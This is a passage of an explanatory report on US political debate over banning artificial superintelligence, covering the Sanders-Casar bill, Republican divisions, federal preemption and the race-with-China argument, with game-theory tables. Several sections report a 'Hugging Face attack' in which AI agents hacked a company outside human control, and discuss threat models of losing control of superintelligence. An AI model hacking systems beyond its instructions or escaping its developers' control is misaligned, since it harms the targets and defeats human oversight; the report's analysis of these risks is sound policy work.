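The sponsors don't deny that the bill would affect existing systems. In their press release, they describe what today's models can do and conclude, "That is unacceptable", so they seem to regard these abilities as a reason for the law. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is reassuring for scientists who use a specialised program to predict the shapes of proteins, but less so for those who use the same general-purpose models that can write malware.

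Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because American law already bans possessing biological weapons, even if no one has released them. But such a law has to separate dangerous things from harmless ones, and some of the traits listed in the bill don't. Read literally, a ban on AI that can deceive humans would cover a poker program that bluffs.

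The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer who knew that a new model might learn to hack could be committing a crime by starting the training run. The sponsors could reply that nobody should start such a run, but setting measurable thresholds for each trait would still make the law fairer, because the engineer would know in advance what it forbids.

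### Who supports the ban, and could it pass?

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. According to Cappelletti, one is Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Another is Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company. He thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support doesn't show how many of their colleagues want a legal ban. In the Data for Progress poll, taken before the bill's text was public, 68% of voters backed the plan.

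Some people who take the danger seriously still think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, supports an AI agency and might support a pause, even one lasting several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. A pause could end once researchers learned how to make AI safe, but lifting a permanent ban would take a new act of Congress. Marcus was responding to the announcement on 3 September, before the full bill was available.

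The bill has very little chance of passing soon. Republicans control the current Congress, and if the bill hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Even if the next Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. For now the bill mainly puts pressure on other Democrats. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see a ban as a priority for the party's potential presidential candidates, and quotes Sanders saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

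Casar has since made a narrower proposal, to pause research on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI". He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" on this, and that some Republicans might support it. He wanted the ban to last until people have "better control on the situation".

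The narrower ban is closer to what Amodei asked for later that month, a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. It also avoids the problem of the bluffing poker program. But Casar still needs to define recursive self-improvement. When asked how the narrower ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term only once and never defines it. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training software is already using AI to improve AI, so a workable law would have to say how much of the research AI may do.

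In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The speech had no legal effect, despite the headline, because only the president can declare a national emergency under federal law.

### Why progressives connect superintelligence with jobs and wealth

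Sanders and Casar often talk about losing control of AI and losing jobs to it as parts of one problem. In *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), Casar calls for Democrats to become "AI populists", politicians who oppose AI companies mainly because they concentrate wealth and power. He wanted Democrats to side with working people who sense that AI will make "a few billionaires into trillionaires" while leaving millions of Americans "poorer, less safe and less free". In the bill's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders likewise promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control.

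Progressives argue that both dangers arise because a few companies decide how fast to develop AI and keep most of the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. A company doesn't compensate the clerks it replaces for their lost years of work, and it could not compensate anyone if it lost control of a superintelligence. Progressives conclude that the public should make these decisions through the government. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and says that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

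Sanders had already combined these concerns in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. PC Gamer quotes him saying that AI and robotics would affect "our economy, our democracy, our privacy rights" and even "our very survival as human beings". The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The bill cites warnings from Hinton and Bengio as well as the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. So people who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills and people who fear extinction could support the same measure.

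But the two concerns can also call for different policies. A ban on superintelligence would not help a call-centre worker whose employer replaces her with an existing chatbot. Sanders wants to tax AI companies' stock to finance a public fund, which would address inequality but could work against the ban. If the fund held the companies' shares, the public would gain when the companies grew, and a ban on their most ambitious product would probably make the shares less valuable. Public ownership also would not make a superintelligence safe.

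### Is superintelligence a distraction from present harms?

Some critics on the left think politicians should stop talking about superintelligence and deal with what AI companies are doing now. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mock recent essays by Altman, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, and look for the motives behind them, in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Bender and three co-authors made a related argument in 2023 in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and left out exploited workers, data theft, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

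The critics suspect that talk of superintelligence helps the companies, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound more valuable. This is a fair reason to distrust an executive's essay, but a weaker reason to distrust Sanders, who wants to make the product illegal. The July attack also weakened the distinction between present and future harms, since AI agents acting outside human control have already harmed a company.

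Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction don't make the public forget other problems. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But the experiments don't show how legislators divide their time. A bill focused on hacking and self-modification wouldn't cover a hiring program that rejects older applicants, and Congress might not get around to a second bill.

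Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, separates the two concerns for the opposite reason. His bill addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, and deliberately leaves out AI as a tool that people use (Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*). Sherman wants more research on this danger, but he exaggerates when he says that "virtually no research" is under way. The leading companies and several institutes study how to keep AI from pursuing its own goals, though they spend far less on this than on making AI more capable.

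### What other Democrats want instead

Many Democrats prefer rules that companies could meet while still building better models. When the Sanders-Casar bill came out, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey is closer to the industry's position, and wrote a bill for voluntary standards with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Gottheimer also helps lead a House Democratic commission on AI that Jeffries created in December 2025, partly to build the party's ties with technology companies. Casar's complaint about voluntary commitments applies to Gottheimer's approach, but not to Khanna's if the inspections are mandatory.

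Governors have more power to act, at least while Congress is deadlocked. On 18 September Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI on 22 September. Cappelletti describes both governors as potential presidential candidates who want to show that they take the issue seriously.

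Newsom has moved towards regulation gradually. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California can't ban superintelligence for the whole country, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, so its rules apply to most of the companies that say they are trying to build it.

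## Why are Republicans divided over it?

Republicans disagree about superintelligence because their party includes people who want AI companies to grow as fast as possible, people who want to curb those companies' power, and people who think some machines should never exist. Trump has mostly sided with the companies. In September 2026 more than a dozen Republican members of Congress publicly took the danger more seriously than he did, though they had not agreed on an alternative to his policy.

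### What the camps believe

The technology right consists of investors, executives and their allies in the White House, such as Sacks. They believe that prosperity and military strength depend on AI, and they suspect that safety rules will mainly give officials power over it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cost lives that AI could have saved. By that reasoning, a ban on superintelligence could cost more lives than any other rule, provided that people could control the machine. This camp also distrusts international rules. *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (Clark, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, presented the president's UN speech as a defence of American leadership against "globalist" control.

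Opponents call this camp "accelerationists", but not all its members want to speed up AI development. In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, Bannon named Musk as one of the accelerationists' powerful friends, yet Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

Populists such as Bannon and Senator Hawley of Missouri see AI mainly as a threat to workers and families from companies they already disliked. Hawley had fought social media firms over their treatment of conservatives long before he took up AI. At a conference of nationalist conservatives in September 2025, he argued that transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, was incompatible with American ideals.

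Right-wing populists have much in common with Casar's "AI populists", but they are less willing than Sanders to let the government own companies. When Trump suggested that the government take shares in the largest AI companies, Hawley said that he was "not a huge fan of the government owning industry", according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Ted Cruz, a Texas senator much friendlier to the AI industry, also objected.

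Religious and traditional conservatives believe that people have dignity because they are human, however clever they are, so a machine that outperformed everyone would not deserve to replace anyone. *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, in the evangelical magazine WORLD, contrasts these conservatives' love of stability with the technology right's "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build things without asking regulators first. It calls their alliance a "shotgun marriage". *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, in Chronicles, complains that Andreessen answered the pope's appeal for moral seriousness about AI with a mocking meme.

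*How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) puts populists and religious conservatives in a single camp, the "Skeptics", along with two governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The grouping makes sense for current policy, because both groups want to keep children away from some chatbots and restrict data centres. But they might disagree about superintelligence itself. If a company built a safe superintelligence and shared the profits with the workers it replaced, populists would lose their main reason to object, while religious conservatives might still think it wrong to create a successor to humanity.

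One sceptic told The Daily Signal that the pro-family, populist and national-security groups opposed to accelerationists made up more than 80% of Trump's base. That probably overstates opposition to fast AI development, since only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. Bannon conceded that the accelerationists were still "by far the strongest" on paper, because of their connections in the White House. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* similarly argues that the partnership between technologists and traditional conservatives collapsed within a year and that the technology industry's priorities prevailed.

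### Did policy change when Trump's words did?

Trump first responded to Amodei by playing down the danger, saying that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026). He went much further on Monday 14 September, writing on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT". *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) quotes this post and others in which he called AI risk a "HOAX" pushed by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". A week later he said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

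By mid-October he sounded more cautious. The Russian state outlet RT reported on 15 October that he had said AI must not become "too super". In his *60 Minutes* interview in November he said he could accept some guardrails, but on 9 November RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported him saying that the risks of AI were exaggerated and controllable. On 4 December he again conceded that "super" might sometimes be too super.

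These statements may be more consistent than they look. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that by "hoax" Trump meant only the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. Someone can reject that prediction and still want safeguards against hacking. But Johnson's reading doesn't fit everything Trump wrote, because Trump also wrote that his own intelligence is the only guardrail needed, which means rejecting much milder measures too.

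Policy shifted a little before Trump's tone softened. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, AI companies agreed at the White House to voluntary standards. These included independent audits and safeguards to stop AI systems from hacking into others, according to Slashdot's summary of Reuters' reporting, *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Christoph (2026), in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, described its task as reining in AI without giving up America's lead. That aim differs from relying on the president's intelligence alone.

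Neither step created a binding rule. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can only coordinate powers that its members' agencies already have. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can already act against a company that deceives customers about safety. Two of the force's four leaders come from the technology business. Emil Michael was an executive at Uber, and Scott Kupor was a partner in Andreessen's investment firm. Their backgrounds support Bannon's point about who has access to the White House, but don't show how the two will act.

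### How many Republicans disagree with Trump?

Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax" and advised anyone telling Trump otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk" that AI systems would become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually stay close to Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

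Kennedy was clearly talking about something like superintelligence. Other lawmakers may have had more ordinary risks in mind, and Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota was talking at least partly about votes when he called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". A dozen or so is a small share of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, and the lawmakers who agreed to speak may not be typical. Tillis was about to retire, so he had less to fear from Trump's supporters. Still, Republicans in Congress rarely contradict Trump by name, and it is unusual for so many to do it within a few days.

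The party's leaders in Congress also differ. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting that Thune wanted regulation with a "light touch" and praised most of Trump's approach, while Johnson preferred a voluntary framework. Other Republicans distrust the AI companies so much that they dismiss the warnings as a money grab.

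Conservative activists were already arguing about AI before Amodei's essay. On 9 September, as Trump prepared to speak elsewhere in Dallas, a policy forum for the new right staged a debate between Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism who has worked with Bannon, and Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the defence software company Palantir. Allen called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies", presumably a reference to the Hugging Face attack. He was describing a loss of control over AI in terms his audience already used about the border. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) described the audience as "hard-right", so the result is better evidence about activists than about Republican voters in general.

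Politicians also had local reasons to keep their distance from Trump, and a politician can support a pause on new data centres without any view on superintelligence. Bobic (2026), in *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution*, reported that many Republican candidates had promised such a pause while Trump was promoting the centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong Trump supporter in a close race, reversed himself and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits, according to a photo caption in Leubsdorf (2026), *Trump's adamant AI stance*.

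### What does Hawley propose?

Hawley has gone further than most of his party by proposing laws that would bind AI companies. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It would also require the Energy Department to suggest ways for Congress to prevent or manage the development of superintelligence. After Amodei's essay, the two senators pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

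Hawley's more recent proposals concern who pays or goes to prison when AI does harm. Around 11 September he opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Common Dreams, *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, 2026), and on 30 September he held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. By the next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

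The bill addresses a difficulty with the main federal law against hacking, which generally applies to people who break into a computer intentionally. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers without anyone telling it to, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended the crime. Hawley also wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Under such standards, the maker of a defective product can often be liable even if it was not careless.

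Liability appeals to conservatives who dislike regulators, because a company can decide for itself how to avoid lawsuits. It works best for harms a company can pay for. A developer that might owe $50 million for a hacked hospital has a good reason to test its agents, but no company could pay for the loss of control over a superintelligence, and the courts might no longer exist to hear the case. The bill with Blumenthal would do more about superintelligence because it would require tests before release. Those tests could still come too late if a dangerous system escaped while its developer was using it internally.

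Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) says Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Politico reported that his comments at the hearing drew praise from Democrats, some of whom had avoided working with him since he voted against certifying the 2020 election.

### What does Vance mean by "Frankenstein"?

Vice President JD Vance has ties to all three camps. He worked as a venture capitalist, wrote a memoir about a struggling industrial region, and converted to Catholicism in 2019. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In September 2026 he sounded warier, and defended AI with a reference to Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel who loses control of the living being he creates.

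In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) calls Vance's stance on AI a "half-skeptical act" and sees it as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. In Galbraith's view, Vance is trying to sound worried enough for anxious voters without losing the support of technology companies.

Farrell's *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith* discusses an earlier speech in which Vance tried to reconcile the technology right with conservatives who put the common good first. Farrell argues that a tension is probably urgent when a politician keeps denying that it matters. But he adds that earlier conservative coalitions had similar weak points and lasted for decades. If Farrell is right, Vance's mixed messages come from having to hold his coalition together, and another vice president might well sound the same.

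Vance may also simply be worried. In May 2025, well before the issue had much value in an election, he told *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence and may lose control of it. But his public position on policy has stayed close to Trump's. At the signing of the company accord, about nine days after Galbraith's article, he praised cooperating with AI companies rather than regulating them.

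### Should federal law override state AI laws?

These differences have been clearest in a fight over preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. The technology right wants a single national standard, because companies would otherwise have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules, and a large state like California could in effect regulate the whole country. Sceptics reply that Congress has passed almost no AI rules of its own, so overriding the states' rules would leave nothing in their place. Most state AI laws cover matters such as children's chatbots and faked images, but California's law on safety plans and incident reports is one of the few binding American rules for companies trying to build superintelligence.

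In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, and only Republicans voted in favour. Seventeen Republican governors then asked Congress to drop the AI provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Neither vote is a good measure of the split. House members were voting on a huge package of tax cuts and spending, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known the AI provision was there and would have voted against the bill because of it. In the Senate, some supporters of preemption, including Cruz, voted to remove the provision once it was clear that they would lose. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, later insisted that the danger of AI was not a hoax, so a Republican can take the risks seriously and still want the federal government, not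 the states, to deal with them.

When Congress did not act, Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order relied on lawsuits and funding because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Bannon and other Trump supporters objected. Lawmakers who disliked the order avoided criticising Trump directly, according to The Hill, as summarised by Raw Story. Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) found that no Republican in Congress known for caution about AI had condemned the order by the following afternoon. They had had less than a day to respond, but Republicans disagreed much more openly in September 2026, by which time the Hugging Face attack and the approaching midterms had probably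 made disagreement less risky.

Republicans in state government had less reason to keep quiet. In March 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who used to work for Google, defended his AI bill after the White House sent a memo opposing it. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported him saying that Congress was in gridlock and that states had to protect children themselves. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, said she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing, because it took too long. In Congress, Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah told NOTUS that states could show the federal government how to regulate AI well. The same article quoted a memo that called preemption "politically fraught" and advised Republicans to show voters, especially young ones, that they did not side with Big Tech.

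A compromise is possible in principle, because a federal law can set either a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Amodei's November proposal mostly sets a minimum. Strict federal rules that states could not exceed might also satisfy sceptics who care more about having rules than about who writes them, but the White House wants a national standard mainly to keep the rules light. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the states' AI laws.

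## How does competition with China serve as an argument for building it?

Republicans who want light federal AI rules often make the race argument, that the United States must not slow AI development because China would take the lead. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. Speaker Johnson wanted some safety measures but said that losing America's edge over China "would be a national security threat".

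### From an essay to a slogan

The best-known version of the argument dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superintelligence team, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He wrote that even nuclear weapons might not protect the losing side, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based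 on his forecasts.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years over China so that it could use some of that time for safety, for example by stopping for six months at a dangerous moment. With a lead of only two months, he wrote, there would be "no margin at all for safety".

That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the idea into a proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is what most people would call superintelligence. AI and data centre companies would get multiyear government contracts and top priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the report, though they were voting on 32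 recommendations at once. The same day, the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, criticised the commission for calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* shows that the report's description of the two countries as "neck and neck" referred to emerging technologies in general. By February 2025 Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

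By then, DeepSeek had made the competition much more visible. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public models. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, and investors wondered whether American companies needed so many expensive chips. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Trump called R1 a wake-up call.

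In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". The administration argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan focused on data centres, exports and wider use of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

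By September 2026 Trump had reduced the argument to a slogan and left out the part about safety. Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead so that it could slow down, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

### Which race?

Much of the rivalry with China over AI has nothing to do with superintelligence. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, and two days later Representative Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest. Mast was speaking at an event on export controls, the rules on which chips and other technology American companies may sell abroad (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). A politician can want strict controls on chips and still want nobody to build superintelligence,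 as Bannon does. The commission also put export controls and its AGI programme in separate recommendations.

Superintelligence is the only kind of AI for which people seriously argue that the winner might take everything. In trade and everyday use, the runner-up can still do well. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) found that the Chinese start-up Moonshot charged half as much for its newest model as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. A business that needs cheap translation may not care which model is smarter. A country can also gain a great deal by using last year's models in its factories and hospitals.

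The contests overlap because the same chips serve all of them. A pause on every advanced model, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would hold back American products that compete with Chinese ones today. A ban that in practice covered only superintelligence would harm trade much less.

### Could anyone win, and for how long?

As an argument for building superintelligence, the race argument needs four premises:

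1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. The first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.
3. China is close behind and trying to build it.
4. Slowing down would give up the American lead.

Nobody has shown that superintelligence is feasible, but many experts expect something close to it. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have since moved earlier. A government doesn't need to be certain before it prepares. If superintelligence proved impossible, racing towards it would waste money, while banning it would do little harm.

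A lasting advantage is harder to establish. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal a finished system from an American company and run it with less caution. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe.

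Aschenbrenner answers that a lead of four years, or even a few months, would matter far more if machines were improving themselves during it. But his argument depends on an intelligence explosion, which nobody has observed. New weapons would also have to go through procurement and production, however quickly machines designed them.

### How close is China?

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American companies. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked for the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored as high as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index that combines many AI tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot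 published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because Moonshot released nothing better. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at its launch. America's best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China was ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines tests of hacking and related skills into an index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on it. OpenAI's models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven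 months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Other measures give different estimates of the gap. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that an earlier Moonshot model could narrow the gap within "weeks", but by Raschka's method that model was 95 days behind at launch. Willison found that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second in the world on one general index when it came out in October. But *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results may be more accurate.

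All these figures compare models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a Chinese company may have something better that it hasn't released. The figures also don't measure the distance to superintelligence. Matching a result is often easier than achieving it first. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. A Chinese company would probably need far more computing power to overtake American companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

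### Is Beijing trying to build it?

The evidence that China's government is racing to superintelligence is weak. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes a ban, has pointed out that Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba's plans don't prove what Beijing wants, just as Meta's don't prove what Washington wants. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Aschenbrenner himself wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognised the importance of AGI, so his argument relied on a forecast of their behaviour. Chinese officials have called for international cooperation, but this doesn't prove that China isn't racing, since a government could do both.

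The commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward here. The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because it feared a German one. In late 1944 American investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the project continued.

Defenders of the race argument can reply that it's safer to assume the worst, since Beijing could change its mind quickly and Washington might not find out for months. This is a good reason to watch China closely and protect American companies' secrets, but a weaker reason to race, because Chinese leaders who see America racing may decide they have to race too.

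### Would slowing down give up the lead?

That depends on how long the slowdown lasts and who takes part. Anthropic's 42-day delay was nearly half as long as the 93-day gap that Raschka measured. If every American company had waited that long while Moonshot carried on, the lead might have shrunk by almost half. But only Anthropic delayed, so the country lost much less of its lead. The lead would also shrink more slowly if Chinese companies were partly learning from American models, because a slowdown would leave them less to learn from.

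If the United States alone slowed down for several years, China would very probably catch up, which is why Lifland wants an international agreement.

The three-month lead is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted a lead of two years and said that two months would leave no margin for safety. America could try to lengthen its lead with tighter security and chip controls. Without a longer lead, even if America won, it would probably have little time to check that its machine was safe.

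### The race as a two-player game

A payoff table from game theory shows how much the argument depends on what winning would be worth. Each country can slow down or race. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's, with higher numbers being better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
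| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

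Now suppose that a country that races alone may lose control of what it builds, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States now does better by slowing too, which gets it 3 instead of 2.5. Slowing together is therefore stable, because neither country gains by racing instead. But racing together is also stable, because a country that slowed alone would drop from 2 to 1. Each country's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these numbers, slowing is better only if a country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow.

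The payoff of 2.5 could come from a 15% chance of losing control, if that outcome is worth −6:

(0.85 × 4) + (0.15 × −6) = 2.5

Someone who puts the chance at 5% would get 3.5 instead, and would race even if China slowed. Two people can therefore agree about how close China is and what it wants, but disagree about racing because one thinks the winner is more likely to lose control. Much of what politicians present as a dispute about China is really about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

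Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, made a similar argument a month after the commission's report. They called the situation a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and argued that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous. For example, if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to start a war before the winner gets it.

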